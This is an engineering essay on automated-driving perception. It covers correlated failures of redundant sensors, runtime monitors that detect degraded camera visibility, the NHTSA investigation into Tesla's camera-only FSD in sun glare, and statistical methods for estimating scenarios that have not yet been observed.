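### What independence is worth

The single miss per million in the table comes from multiplying 1/1,000 by 1/1,000. This is correct only if the radar is equally likely to miss whether or not the camera does.

Independent channels could greatly reduce test effort. Gottschalk and colleagues estimated how many labelled images it would take to prove, without further assumptions, that a perception component is safer than human drivers by a set margin. Their most favourable case required 1.5 trillion images, which would cost 1.16 trillion euros to label, about a third of Germany's economic output in 2019. With two independent channels, each has to meet a much easier target, and the total falls to about 52 million images.

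Now suppose that the two sensors share a weakness. Among a million encounters with an object, each sensor still misses 1,000. Half of those misses occur in heavy spray, which covers 1 percent of encounters. Each sensor therefore misses 500 of the 10,000 objects in spray, or 5 percent. Even if the two sensors err independently within the spray, both miss

10,000 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 25

objects there. The other 990,000 encounters add only about 0.25. The joint rate is about 25 in a million, which is 25 times what simple multiplication predicts.

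If the objects that the camera misses in spray tend to be ones the lidar also misses, such as black cars, both sensors could miss as many as 500 objects in a million. Each sensor's own miss rate is the same whether the pair misses 1, 25 or 500 in a million, so testing the sensors separately cannot show which of these joint rates is correct.

However, only joint errors that affect safety should count. Weast (2020) argues in *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* that engineers should consider only sensing failures that would make the car break the rules of a verifiable safety model, such as one that prescribes minimum distances. Weast worked for Intel and its subsidiary Mobileye, which promotes such a model, but the principle is sound. If both sensors place a parked car 10 centimetres too far to the left, their shared error may not affect how the automated car drives.

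### Why some inputs are hard for everyone

The spray example is a case of a general result from software engineering. In the 1980s, some engineers hoped to make software more reliable by having several teams independently write the same program, then voting on the programs' outputs. *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985), a NASA paper, shows when this would succeed.

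They describe each possible input x by a number θ(x), the proportion of programmers whose program would fail on it. Later writers call this the difficulty of the input. If two teams are chosen at random from the same population, the probability that both fail on input x is θ(x)². Averaged over all inputs, weighted by how often each occurs, this gives

P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

where E is the average and Var the variance. The term (E[θ])² is the probability that independence predicts. A variance cannot be negative, so two programs fail together at least as often as independence predicts, and strictly more often if difficulty varies at all. In the spray example, the average is 1 in 1,000, which contributes 1 in a million, and the variance contributes another 24.

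The programmers in this model do not copy from or talk to one another. Their programs fail together because some inputs are harder than others. Adding more programs and taking a majority vote can make failure more likely on the hardest inputs. If 70 percent of programs fail on an input, a majority vote among three of them fails 78 percent of the time.

Unlike these programs, a camera and a radar have different difficulties. With a separate difficulty function for each, the variance in the formula becomes a covariance, which can be negative. Suppose low sun causes half of the camera's misses, a different condition causes half of the radar's, and each condition covers 1 percent of encounters, with no overlap. Both sensors then miss the same encounter about 0.76 times in a million, slightly less often than if their errors were independent. This is the best argument for combining sensors that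 work on different physical principles, but it fails wherever a condition is hard for both.

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The students were told not to discuss the work with one another, and each program had to pass its own set of 200 tests. Knight and Leveson then ran every version on a million random cases and compared the results with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

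Six of the 27 programs never failed, and the worst succeeded in 99 percent of cases. But two or more programs failed together in 1,255 cases, compared with about 126 expected from their individual failure rates if the failures were independent. A statistical test rejected independence at the 99 percent confidence level. In two cases, eight programs failed at once.

Several shared mistakes came from programmers misunderstanding the problem in the same way. For example, more than one programmer checked whether three points lie on a straight line by testing for an angle of zero, forgetting 180 degrees. The researchers did not attribute the shared failures to the specification or to contact between students, since programs from different universities also failed together. They cautioned that the result concerns one small program, and that voting might still improve reliability, though by less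 than independence would predict.

### Putting a number on dependence

Berk and colleagues, from the Technical University of Munich and Audi, applied this idea to sensors. In their 2017 model, the probability of an error varies between measurement cycles, following a beta distribution with mean p. Given that probability, the sensors err independently. The probability that exactly k of n sensors err is then the beta-binomial formula

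P(k) = C(n,k) · B(α + k, β + n − k) / B(α, β)

where C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k sensors from n, B is the beta function, α = p(1 − ρ)/ρ and β = (1 − p)(1 − ρ)/ρ. The number ρ is the correlation between the errors of any two sensors. When errors are rare and ρ is much larger than p, it is approximately the probability that one sensor errs given that another has erred. In the spray example it is about 0.024.

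This is Eckhardt and Lee's model of varying difficulty, with a particular distribution assumed for the difficulty. If three identical sensors each make one dangerous error in 10 million hours and their errors are independent, a two-out-of-three vote would make a dangerous error about once in 2.4 billion billion hours. With a correlation of 0.00001 between the sensors' errors, the rate is about 7 million times higher.

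Berk and colleagues also calculated how much test driving is needed to show that the three-sensor system makes at most one dangerous error in 10 million hours. If the sensors' errors are independent, each sensor may err once in 20 hours, and 40 hours of error-free driving are enough. The test takes about 5,900 hours if the correlation is 0.0001, and 19.2 million hours if the errors are completely dependent. By the same formula, the spray example's correlation of 0.024 requires about 1.4 million hours. Redundancy would still cut the driving by more than nine-tenths, but the test would remain impractical for most companies.

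The correlation between pairs of sensors does not determine how often three sensors all miss the same object. If a third sensor of the same kind is added to the spray example, the beta-binomial formula predicts that all three miss the object in about 1.2 encounters per million. But the same pairwise correlation is consistent with a rare condition, covering about 24 encounters in a million, in which all three sensors always miss. For a car that brakes when any one sensor reports an object, the true miss rate would then be twenty times what the formula predicts. Eckhardt and Lee had already doubted that a single correlation coefficient could capture how the probability of joint failure varies with the input.

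Gottschalk and colleagues calculated that proving the correlation between sensor errors is low enough takes about as much data as testing the combined system directly. To meet a target of one joint miss in a million encounters, two sensors that each miss 1 in 1,000 need a correlation of no more than about 0.001. By their formula, showing this at 95 percent confidence takes about 2.7 million encounters, while a direct test takes about 3 million without a joint miss.

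### Estimating errors without knowing the truth

Test drives are also expensive because somebody has to establish what was really on the road. Berk, Schubert and colleagues (2019), in *Reliability Assessment of Safety-Critical Sensor Information*, propose estimating the error rates by comparing the sensors with one another, which would let ordinary cars collect the evidence.

If the sensors' errors are independent, their error rates can be estimated from their reports alone. For example, if the radar and lidar both report a car and the camera does not, the camera has probably missed one. With three sensors, each place on the road yields one of eight patterns of reports, and the frequencies of these patterns give seven independent numbers. The seven unknowns are three miss rates, three false alarm rates and the share of places that contain an object. The frequencies determine these unknowns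 as long as the sensors are better than guessing.

Dependent errors add two unknowns, a correlation for misses and another for false alarms. That makes nine unknowns, which seven frequencies cannot determine. Engineers can add a fourth sensor, which raises the number of frequencies to 15, or assume that some of the error rates are equal. Either way, the answer also depends on the assumed form of dependence, such as the beta-binomial formula. On synthetic data, Berk and colleagues recovered the correct reliabilities when the statistical model was adequate. They describe checking that adequacy without a reference truth as the main difficulty.

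In the spray example, suppose the engineers count the camera's misses among the 999,000 objects that the radar reported. They find 975 and estimate a miss rate of 0.098 percent, close to the true 0.1 percent. If they assume independence and multiply the two sensors' miss rates, they predict about one joint miss per million objects. The 25 real joint misses are not in their data, because a place where every sensor reports nothing looks like an empty road. Their estimates for the individual sensors can therefore be accurate while their estimate of the joint miss rate is too low by a factor of 26.

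Even estimates of the individual rates have only partly succeeded on real data. Kryda, Berk and colleagues (2021), in *Validating an Approach to Assess Sensor Perception Reliabilities Without Ground Truth*, compared the estimates with labelled recordings and found that they agreed in order of magnitude but did not match exactly. Errors of that size grow when engineers multiply the rates, so if two miss rates are each three times too low, their product is nine times too low. In a later test on Waymo's public data, Kryda, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Redundant Sensor-Based Perception Sensor Reliability Estimation from Field Tests without Reference Truth*, came close to the true reliabilities, but their estimates were sensitive to the method's parameters.

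Later detections could fill part of the gap. If every sensor misses a standing car at 80 metres, at least one usually detects it at 20 metres, and engineers can then go back through the recording and count the earlier misses. This would not work for an object that no sensor ever detects, unless the vehicle hits it.

### Shared data, labels and code

Two sensors with different physics can still fail together because the same people built the software behind them. Gottschalk and colleagues measured how much separate development helps, using pairs of small networks that classified handwritten letters or everyday photographs. When both networks learned from the same images, their errors had a correlation of 0.71 for letters and about 0.73 for photographs. Training them on separate images reduced the correlations to about 0.58 and 0.65. Changing the networks' architecture or random starting weights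 made almost no difference.

They also trained networks to avoid making the same mistakes. A mild version of this improved the pair's combined accuracy by almost one percentage point. A strong version reduced the correlation to below 0.3, but the networks' average accuracy dropped from 91 to about 72 percent. Making errors more independent helps little if it also makes both networks less accurate.

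To stand in for different sensors, the researchers gave five networks views of the same three-dimensional digit from different angles. The correlation fell to about 0.25, which was still far too high for the multiplication argument. They say the figures from these toy images do not carry over directly to cameras, lidar and radar. A camera and a radar may well have less correlated errors than two views of a digit, but nobody should assume their errors are independent without measuring the correlation.

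For letters, the errors coincided almost completely on the images where the networks were most confident, possibly because some of those images were mislabeled and both networks were marked wrong for sensible answers. Wrong labels in the training data also cause real errors. Suppose people draw boxes on camera images and project them onto the lidar data. Where glare hides a car from the annotators, the car's lidar points have no box, and the lidar network learns to treat them as background. The lidar detector then shares the camera's weakness in low sun, even though the lidar recorded the car clearly.

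Testing can have a similar effect. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines a trade-off in which debugging makes each program more reliable but may make the programs less diverse. If engineers retrain the camera and lidar detectors on the same past failures, both will improve but will still have difficulty with conditions missing from those failures.

Finally, in late fusion every report passes through one piece of software, which must match the camera's box with the radar's echo. If the two clocks differ by 50 milliseconds, a car approaching at 80 km/h appears more than a metre out of place, and the software may treat two correct reports of it as two unconfirmed objects. In the Tempe crash, the sensors fed a tracker that discarded the woman's track whenever her label changed, so adding another sensor to the same tracker might not have helped. The 2018 paper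 by Berk and colleagues leaves errors of this kind out of its explicit calculation and lists them, along with dependence between different sensor technologies, as an open problem.

### Cameras alone

Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, has pushed for self-driving cars that use only cameras, while competitors such as Waymo also use lidar (TAG24, *Tesla's "self-driving" systems under increased scrutiny as regulator expands probe*). There is a serious engineering case for using cameras alone.

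Road signs, lane markings and traffic lights are made to be seen, so an automated car whose camera fails has to stop driving normally, whatever other sensors it has. Adding sensors also leads to more disagreements between them, and to more false braking if one sensor alone can trigger the brakes. Cheap hardware can go into far more cars, which then collect more of the rare images needed to train a detector. And since nobody can easily prove that two sensors fail independently, a company that adds lidar still cannot claim the one-in-a-million figure in its safety case.

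The last point is right about what can be proved, but a second sensor still makes the car safer. In the spray example, it cuts misses from 1,000 to 25 in a million, although the sensors are far from independent. Passengers benefit from this whether or not the manufacturer can prove it. The argument from a blind camera also leaves out the distance the car needs to stop. At 80 km/h this is at least 31 metres, and until the car stops, a radar or lidar may be the only sensor that can help it avoid a standing car.

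More training images can help a network recognise a car that the camera recorded, but they cannot restore an edge that the sensor never captured because glare saturated the pixels. A second forward camera helps little, since the same sun shines into both. Cassel, Bergenhem and colleagues (2020), in *On Perception Safety Requirements and Multi Sensor Systems for Automated Driving Systems*, state that systems at level 3 and above can meet their safety requirements on perception only through redundant sensor hardware. They also acknowledge that it is hard to specify how much redundancy is needed. A requirement that leaves this open could be met by two sensors that both fail in fog.

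The objection about false braking is stronger for driver assistance than for a robotaxi. An attentive driver can make up for some extra misses, but a robotaxi has no driver, so a cautious response to a single sensor's report is easier to justify.

The US investigation into Tesla crashes in glare and dust does not settle the dispute, because it does not compare similar cars with and without lidar on the same roads. A company that runs both sensors could make a useful comparison by counting the objects in its low-sun recordings that the lidar detected and the cameras missed, but it would have to search separately for objects that both missed.

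## Detecting degraded perception during operation

A second sensor prevents many missed detections but not all, and engineers cannot list every condition that causes the rest. But many conditions affect a camera in the same way. Fog, dust, dew and a greasy windscreen all lower the contrast of the image, so one contrast check covers all four. It also covers conditions the team may not have thought of, such as pollen. A monitor runs such checks while the car drives. When its signal crosses a threshold, the car switches to a safer fallback, such as slowing down or handing control to the driver. This prevents a crash only if the signal comes early enough for the fallback to work.

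### How monitors compute their signals

The simplest monitors check the sensor. A camera can pass its fault checks when visibility is poor, as in the low-sun crash, so a visibility check examines the image itself. It can count pixels at maximum brightness, measure edge sharpness, or search for patches that stay the same while the car moves, which suggest dirt on the lens. In fog, an object at distance d keeps a fraction e^(−3d/V) of its close-up contrast, where V is the visibility that weather services report. If V is 100 metres, a car 60 metres away keeps about 17 percent.

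Glare is harder to measure because it can cover a small area. A car 60 metres ahead fills roughly one-thousandth of a typical camera image, so a bright patch that hides it may barely change a measurement taken over the whole image. The check has to focus on the part of the image that shows the road ahead. Engineers can also train a second network to recognise glare, fog and dust from labelled examples, but it may fail on conditions missing from its training data.

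Another kind of monitor compares several networks that engineers trained separately for the same task. The comparison often uses entropy, H, which is 0 bits when a score is 0 or 1 and reaches 1 bit when the score is 0.5:

disagreement = H(average score) − average of H(each score)

If one network gives a box a score of 0.9 and another gives it 0.1, the average score is 0.5, which has an entropy of 1 bit. Each score alone has an entropy of 0.47 bits, and the disagreement is the difference, 0.53 bits. If both networks give 0.5, the disagreement is zero because both scores indicate an ambiguous image. More training data might resolve the first case but probably not the second.

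Disagreement between networks is little help in detecting an object they all miss. If every network scores the pale car in the glare at 0.02, the monitor detects nothing unusual because the networks agree. This may happen often, since Gottschalk and colleagues found strongly correlated errors in networks trained on the same images. Running several networks on every image also takes several times the computing power of running one.

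A detector of unfamiliar inputs measures how far an image lies from the training data. Inside the perception network, each image becomes a list of numbers, z. Engineers calculate the average list μ over the training images and the covariance matrix Σ, which records how the numbers vary together. The monitor then computes the Mahalanobis distance d, given by

d² = (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)

When a single number describes each image, d is how many standard deviations the image lies from the average. Researchers often set the threshold so that 95 percent of familiar images fall below it. At thirty images a second, such a monitor would flag 1.5 familiar images every second, so a car must either use a much higher threshold or combine many images.

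This monitor can miss failures because it relies on z. Training shapes z to help the network detect the objects in its training images, and information that does not help with that may be lost. A pale car in glare can produce almost the same z as an empty, bright road. Such roads are common in the training data, so the distance is small and the monitor does not flag the image.

Plausibility checks use knowledge from outside the network. A car detected 60 metres ahead in one image cannot be gone a thirtieth of a second later unless something hides it, so the monitor can flag its sudden disappearance. This check misses cars that the detector never found, but a map can provide indirect evidence of missed objects. If the map lists ten signs along a stretch of road and the camera finds three, the view is probably poor, whatever the cause. The map can be out of date, though. Signs are also designed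 to be conspicuous, so a detector that finds them all may still miss a pale car.

### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong outputs

Suppose a detector processes 10,000 images, 100 of which show unfamiliar conditions. It makes errors on 20 of the unfamiliar images and 80 of the familiar ones. A monitor that perfectly identified unfamiliar images would flag all 100 of them. It would catch 20 of the 100 errors and raise an alarm on 80 images that the detector had handled correctly.

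*Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2023) argues that engineers should judge a monitor by the wrong predictions it rejects rather than by how well it detects unfamiliar images. In its experiments on common image datasets, very good detection scores could give a false impression of safety, and comparing monitors by those scores did not show which one was best at catching errors.

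Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that the problem is more basic, because these methods do not properly measure unfamiliarity. Methods based on uncertainty confuse ambiguous images with unfamiliar ones, and methods based on distance assume that unfamiliar images must lie far from the training data. The paper concludes that larger models and more data do not fix these problems. Patel and Jung's October 2026 tests of laser scanners support this view, since uncertainty thresholds set in clear weather often failed in rain.

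A team can instead build a monitor from the detector's recorded errors, which works best on errors like those in the record. Suppose that 80 percent of a detector's misses occur in familiar conditions, where the monitor flags 95 percent of them. The other 20 percent occur in unfamiliar conditions, where it flags 40 percent. Out of every 100 misses, the unflagged ones are

80 × 0.05 + 20 × 0.60 = 4 + 12 = 16

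The monitor catches 84 percent of misses overall, but it catches 95 percent in familiar conditions and only 40 percent in unfamiliar ones. Unfamiliar conditions account for only a fifth of all misses but three-quarters of those the monitor fails to catch. A test set that contained only familiar conditions would not reveal this weakness. Raising the 40 percent rate to 60 would catch more misses than raising the 95 percent rate to 99, although the second improvement is much easier to demonstrate. To measure the rate in unfamiliar conditions, engineers need a sample of conditions that their earlier data did not contain.

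### What the car can do, and how long it takes

The car can sometimes restore the view by wiping off rain, washing off dirt, or shortening the exposure, which may recover some detail in bright light. If that fails, it can restrict the function, for example by not changing lanes. This takes no time but does not help with a stationary car in its own lane. The other responses take time, during which a car at 80 km/h travels a long way.

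| Response at 80 km/h | Time | Distance covered |
|---|---|---|
| Slow to 50 km/h at a gentle 2 m/s² | 4.2 s | 75 m |
| Give the driver ten seconds to take over | 10 s | 222 m |
| Stop gently at 2 m/s² | 11 s | 123 m |
| Stop hard at 8 m/s² | 2.8 s | 31 m |

Slowing down is the most useful of these because the car can adjust its speed to how far ahead it can still detect objects. If that range is 30 metres and the car needs half a second before it brakes hard, it can stop in time from about 66 km/h. If the range drops to 20 metres, the limit is about 52 km/h. To set these limits, the monitor must estimate the range in metres, which is harder than deciding whether the view is good or bad.

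The ten seconds in the table come from UN Regulation 157, which normally requires an automated lane-keeping system to wait that long for the driver before it starts to stop the car. Driver assistance systems allow much less, on the assumption that the driver is already watching. An attentive driver who needs 1.5 seconds to react covers 33 metres before braking and another 31 while braking hard, so the warning must come at least 2.9 seconds before impact. A driver who looks up from a phone and needs five seconds to react must be warned 6.4 seconds before impact, when the standing car is 142 metres away. A monitor that needs evidence about the standing car will usually warn this driver too late, whereas one that reacts to glare on the road can warn before any obstacle is near.

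An early warning also means more false alarms. Suppose that the view is poor for 1 percent of driving time, and the monitor flags 95 percent of that time along with 2 percent of the time when the view is good. It then raises an alarm during 2.93 percent of driving time, and the view is poor for only about a third of that. The driver sees more than a minute of unnecessary warnings in every hour and may stop paying attention to them. A driverless car would slow down or stop for the same false alarms, perhaps on a motorway with traffic close behind. Engineers can raise the alarm threshold to reduce false alarms, but the monitor will then miss more of the time when the view is poor.

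### Tesla's degradation detection

The US investigation into Tesla's FSD is largely about a monitor of this kind. Older Teslas combined a camera with radar. In its answers to an earlier investigation, PE16007, Tesla described separate visibility checks for each sensor. When poor camera visibility switched off the cruise control, the driver saw a message naming the cause and heard a chime, and the car slowed down.

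In mid-2021 Tesla began to replace cameras and radar with cameras alone. It also wrote a degradation detection system, meant to recognise when the cameras' visibility was too poor, and sent it to new and existing cars as a software update. Without radar, the car depended on this software and the driver whenever something blinded the cameras.

The fatal crash happened just after 5 p.m. on 27 November 2023 on Interstate 17 in Arizona, according to CTV News' *U.S. to probe Tesla's 'Full Self-Driving' system after pedestrian killed*. (NHTSA gives the date as 28 November, which is the date in universal time.) Two vehicles had collided and blocked the left lane. A Toyota stopped, and two people got out to direct traffic. A Tesla Model Y then hit the Toyota and one of the two people, a 71-year-old woman, who died at the scene. Sun glare had also caused the earlier collision, according to Transport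 Topics' *Tesla settles lawsuit tied to fatal 2023 FSD crash in Arizona*.

Tesla reported the crash to NHTSA seven months later, on 27 June 2024, and began developing an update to the degradation detection system the next day. On 17 October 2024 NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation, PE24031, based on four crashes in sun glare, fog or airborne dust.

The first summary described the problem as a failure of "engineering controls to react appropriately" to poor visibility. By March 2026 NHTSA was more specific, alleging that the degradation detection system fails to recognise a degraded state and warn the driver. On this view, a camera that cannot see through dust is an accepted limitation, and the defect is that the car keeps driving without warning the driver.

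The evidence for the alleged defect comes from nine crashes. In the crashes it reviewed, NHTSA found that the system did not recognise common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's answers revealed further crashes in which the system did not detect the poor view or warned the driver too late. A plausibility check over time could in principle catch cases where FSD lost track of the vehicle ahead, but not cases where it never detected the vehicle.

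Tesla's analysis found only that the update might have "affected" three of the nine crashes, which is a weaker claim than "prevented", and nothing in it suggests that the update would have changed the other six. Nine crashes are too few for a reliable success rate. If they were a random sample of such crashes, three out of nine would be consistent with a true share anywhere from about 7 to 70 percent. But the sample is not random, and NHTSA describes some of Tesla's updates as responses to crashes in the investigation, so three out of nine, if anything, overstates the share of such crashes that the update would affect.

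On 18 March 2026 NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, EA26002. KSL's *US agency upgrades probe into 3.2 million Tesla vehicles over self-driving crashes* reports that NHTSA must take this step before it can seek a recall. The concern also covers Tesla's later update to the system, and NHTSA planned to analyse six more recent incidents. At that point it did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it.

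### What the regulator asked in July 2026

In its letter of 2 July 2026, NHTSA asks Tesla to describe any visibility conditions that the system cannot recognise. Tesla can describe only the conditions it has already found, so even a complete and honest reply would omit any that nobody has encountered. For each condition that makes the system hand over control, NHTSA also asks how long it takes from the obstruction coming into view to its recognition, from detection to the alert, and from the alert to the system switching itself off. It also asks whether the car brakes or steers in the meantime.

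NHTSA names two monitors, "Legacy Vision Failsafe" and "Vision Failsafe Ranker". For each, it requests the threshold, the numbers of correct alarms, false alarms, missed cases and correctly ignored cases, and how many training and test examples show fog, glare or airborne dust. Engineers could use these figures to calculate the share of poor views that each monitor flags in Tesla's own test data, which corresponds to the 95 percent in the calculation above, but they could not calculate an equivalent of the 40 percent.

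NHTSA also requires Tesla to list the changes it has made since April 2023 to reduce unnecessary braking in poor visibility, and any rise in missed detections that came with them. It also asks why a 2024 update changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. A driver looking away from the screen could hear a chime but would miss a yellow message. Tesla may have wanted to avoid annoying drivers, which would be reasonable if most alerts were false.

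In the letter, NHTSA also requests everything connected with an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", which the agency considers relevant to the limits of a camera-only system. It quotes public statements, such as Elon Musk's "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions", and asks whether they are accurate.

### Tesla's position and the state of the case

On an earnings call in April 2025, Tesla announced a "direct photon-counting" method that it said eliminates the degradation from glare. The method presumably uses the camera's raw light measurements before ordinary image processing discards detail. That could help where processing had washed out the image, but not where the sun had saturated the pixels. NHTSA has asked for test results and a list of the cars that have the method.

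A year later, Musk said that Tesla "did change the cameras some months ago" and that the filings referred to older vehicles, according to MarketBeat. Transport Topics understood him to mean that Tesla had changed the cameras on the older vehicles. If Tesla put the new cameras only in new cars, the change would not help the millions of cars already on the road.

Tesla's detailed defence is not public. Its *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2024) asked NHTSA to keep the marked parts of its first answers confidential permanently, arguing that they would show competitors how FSD performs in reduced visibility. The lawsuit over the Arizona crash was settled on undisclosed terms.

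Answers to the July letter were due on 12 August 2026. Tesla asked for more time on eight of the requests, including those on false braking, driver alerts and the individual crashes, and NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) moved the deadline for those eight to 23 September. The answer on unrecognisable conditions was still due on 12 August. By early December, NHTSA had neither closed the case nor announced a recall.

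### Handing over to a driver who cannot see either

Arizona's public safety department said the Tesla driver in the fatal crash, who was not charged, had the sun in their eyes. Even a perfectly timed alert would have handed control to a driver who was also dazzled. On Tesla's Q1 2025 earnings call, Musk compared the car's cameras and network to human eyes and a brain, and said that "the same strengths and weaknesses will be present" (Rev, *Tesla Q1 2025 Earnings Call*, 2025). If he is right, glare is a common cause that weakens both the detector and its fallback, the driver.

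Drivers may also have stopped watching the road. NHTSA emailed Tesla that one of its functions could encourage drowsy people to use FSD and lead drivers to rely on it too much. After a Tesla hit a parked patrol car in California on 13 October 2026, its driver reportedly told investigators that he had been asleep with FSD on, though they had not confirmed that FSD was on.

Tesla uses a cabin camera to check the driver's face and eyes. Digital Trends (2026) reports that, according to the owner's manual, this check does not work in poor light or when the driver wears sunglasses or a hat that hides the eyes. Low sun can blind the front cameras and dazzle the driver, and because people put on sunglasses when the sun is low, it can also disable the check on whether the driver is watching.

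A car can avoid this dependence on the driver by slowing down as soon as the monitor flags a poor view. Hard braking that starts 20 metres before a standing vehicle is too late at 80 km/h, but at 60 km/h the car stops with more than two metres to spare.

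## Failures that cannot be listed in advance

A second sensor or a monitor can protect a car against some conditions that nobody thought of. The manufacturer still has to argue that the remaining unforeseen conditions are rare or mild enough to accept, and the strength of that argument depends on what the engineers do not know.

### Chance, ignorance and missing factors

Suppose engineers want to predict whether their detector will miss the next standing car. Even if they know exactly how common low sun is, they cannot tell whether this car will be in it. Their estimate of the miss rate in low sun may also be poor, because they tested only 300 approaches. The detector may also miss polished tankers, which are not in their analysis at all.

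Gansch and Adee (2023), in *System Theoretic View on Uncertainties*, distinguish aleatory uncertainty (chance variation), epistemic uncertainty (lack of knowledge about a known factor) and ontological uncertainty (a factor missing from the model). Their example is a universe of two planets. An observer who knows only how often each planet is in each region faces aleatory uncertainty. If the planets are lumpy and the equations treat them as points, the uncertainty is epistemic. The predictions are slightly wrong, and better measurements of the planets will improve them. If there is a third planet, the uncertainty is ontological, and the equations stay wrong until someone adds that planet.

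| Kind of uncertainty | In the example | Earlier methods that deal with it |
|---|---|---|
| Chance variation | Whether the next standing car is in low sun | Probability models such as the Poisson distribution |
| Lack of knowledge | The miss rate in low sun | Scenario tests, miss rates split by condition, Bayesian updating |
| Missing factor | Polished tankers | Random road driving, inspection of recorded misses, restrictions on where the car drives |

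Guide words and control diagrams also help with missing factors, but only when they prompt an analyst to think of one. The rows can overlap, too. If the list contains low sun and white trailers but not the two together, a miss on a white trailer in low sun fits both of the last two rows.

*Safety integrity framework for automated driving* calls the distinction between chance and lack of knowledge "not crucial", because engineers can express both as probabilities and include them in one risk estimate. This is reasonable for those two kinds of uncertainty. For example, if the miss rate in low sun is equally likely to be 5 or 15 percent, the best estimate of the chance of a miss on the next approach is 10 percent. But a hazard that nobody has thought of, such as a polished tanker, has no term in the calculation.

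Gansch and Adee add such a term in an example about a camera that classifies objects as cars or pedestrians. They assume that 60 percent of objects are cars, 30 percent are pedestrians and 10 percent are something else. The camera reports nothing for 4.5 percent of the cars and pedestrians and for 70 percent of the other objects. The other objects account for about 7 of every 11 unreported objects, although they are a tenth of the total. The figures are invented, and the probabilities in the "other" row add up to only 0.9. A real team would need evidence for the 10 percent figure.

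Gansch and Adee expect little from building tolerance into the car, for instance through redundant sensors, because engineers can only design for what they know. They prefer to restrict where the car operates and observe it in the field. They are right about a classifier with a fixed set of labels, but they underrate sensors that work on different physical principles. A radar can detect another car through a cloud of pollen even if nobody on the team considered pollen.

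### Tests that share the model's gaps

Poddey, Brade and colleagues (2019) explain in *On the validation of complex systems operating in open contexts* why the list of conditions can never be complete. A public road is an "open context", with endlessly many features and interactions, and new ones keep appearing. Which features matter also depends on the car, so engineers cannot reuse one list for every design. Even retraining a network may change which features matter.

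Engineers have to reduce the road to a simpler model, and tests derived from that model share its gaps. Poddey and colleagues call a pass in such a test a "misleading argument" and consider it more harmful than missing evidence, because it appears to confirm the model. Koopman, Kane and Black (2019) describe a similar effect in simulation, the "pesticide paradox", in which a team that fixes bugs until every test passes has removed only the bugs those tests can find.

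Analysts can find conditions missing from a model by looking for places where it does not match recorded misses. Adee used this method to discover that his model left out traffic density. The method cannot show how many conditions have yet to cause a miss.

### Estimating what nobody has seen

Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed a way to estimate this while breaking the German Enigma cipher in the Second World War. Suppose a team records n independent encounters on the road and sorts them into types. If f₁ is the number of types that occur exactly once, the Good-Turing estimate is

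chance that the next encounter is of a new type ≈ f₁ / n

If 60 types occur exactly once in a record of 10,000 encounters, the chance that the next encounter will be of a new type is about 0.6 percent. If any one of the 10,000 had come last, it would have been new only if its type occurred nowhere else in the record, and this is true of 60 of them.

The estimate does not require a list of the unseen types, or even a guess at how many there are. It does require that people sort encounters into types consistently, that the future resembles the past, and that the encounters are independent, which ten thousand video frames from one afternoon's drive are not.

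The estimate's accuracy is also limited. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) puts the worst-case average squared error at about 0.61/n. For 10,000 encounters, that means a typical error of 0.8 percentage points in the worst case, which is more than the 0.6 percent in the example. The error is usually much smaller when few types occur only once. Small probabilities are especially hard to estimate. According to *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014), no method can guarantee a small relative error without assumptions about how the types are distributed. If no type occurs exactly once, the estimate is zero, and a safety case should not use that figure.

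The estimate covers only the total probability of all unseen types, as do most published results, according to *Confidence Intervals for Unobserved Events* (2022). The 0.6 percent could be one type that the team did not encounter or thousands of very rare ones. The estimate also leaves out severity. An unseen type could be an oddly shaped caravan that the car handles well, or a person lying in the road. Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026), in *Blind-Spot Mass*, propose weighting each type by its consequences, but nobody can assign consequences to a type that no one has described.

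Software testers use the same estimate. *STADS* (2018) treats each new behaviour of a program as a new species. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) adds that if no test has exposed an error, the estimate gives an upper bound on the chance that the next test will, since an error would be a new species. For 10,000 encounters without a failure, this bound is 0.6 percent. The zero-event formula gives 0.03 percent at 95 percent confidence from the same record, so it is better for bounding the failure rate. The Good-Turing estimate is more useful for deciding, for example, how large the "something else" category in the camera example should be.

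### When is a collection of scenarios complete?

How much of a dataset belongs to rare types depends on who defines the types. Pal and colleagues measured this in recordings from movement sensors worn on the body, counting a type as rare if it had fewer than five examples. In one public dataset, sorting by activity alone gave 14 types. Adding the tilt of the sensor gave 44, and adding the intensity of movement gave 78. With still finer divisions, about 95 percent of the data fell into types with fewer than five examples.

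They found about the same share in 275 hospital admissions sorted by diagnosis code, and they conclude that the problem is general. But when 275 admissions are spread over a long list of diagnoses, most diagnoses will have few examples. A model may also work well on a type with few examples. The results show that operating conditions can be divided very finely, but not that the divisions matter for safety.

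*Did We Test All Scenarios for Automated and Autonomous Driving Systems?* (Hauer, Schmidt and colleagues, 2019) gives a method for deciding when a team can stop collecting traffic data. It uses the coupon collector's problem, which concerns how many football stickers a child must buy to complete an album. The team counts how often each scenario type occurs in its recordings, adds an imaginary type with a chosen frequency, and simulates random draws until every type has appeared. If the team has recorded more scenarios than the simulation requires and no new type has turned up, it counts its list of scenario types as complete down to that frequency.

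In an invented motorway example, a team has recorded 50,000 scenarios of 45 types. To rule out a missing type with a frequency of 1 in 10,000 at 99 percent confidence, it needs 46,561 scenarios. For a frequency of 1 in 100,000, it needs 512,982, so it has to record more. The zero-event formula gives almost the same numbers, because waiting for the rarest type takes most of the draws. Hauer and colleagues acknowledge that the frequency is difficult to choose in advance. They also warn that collecting more data in flat country is unlikely to reveal the scenarios that occur in mountains.

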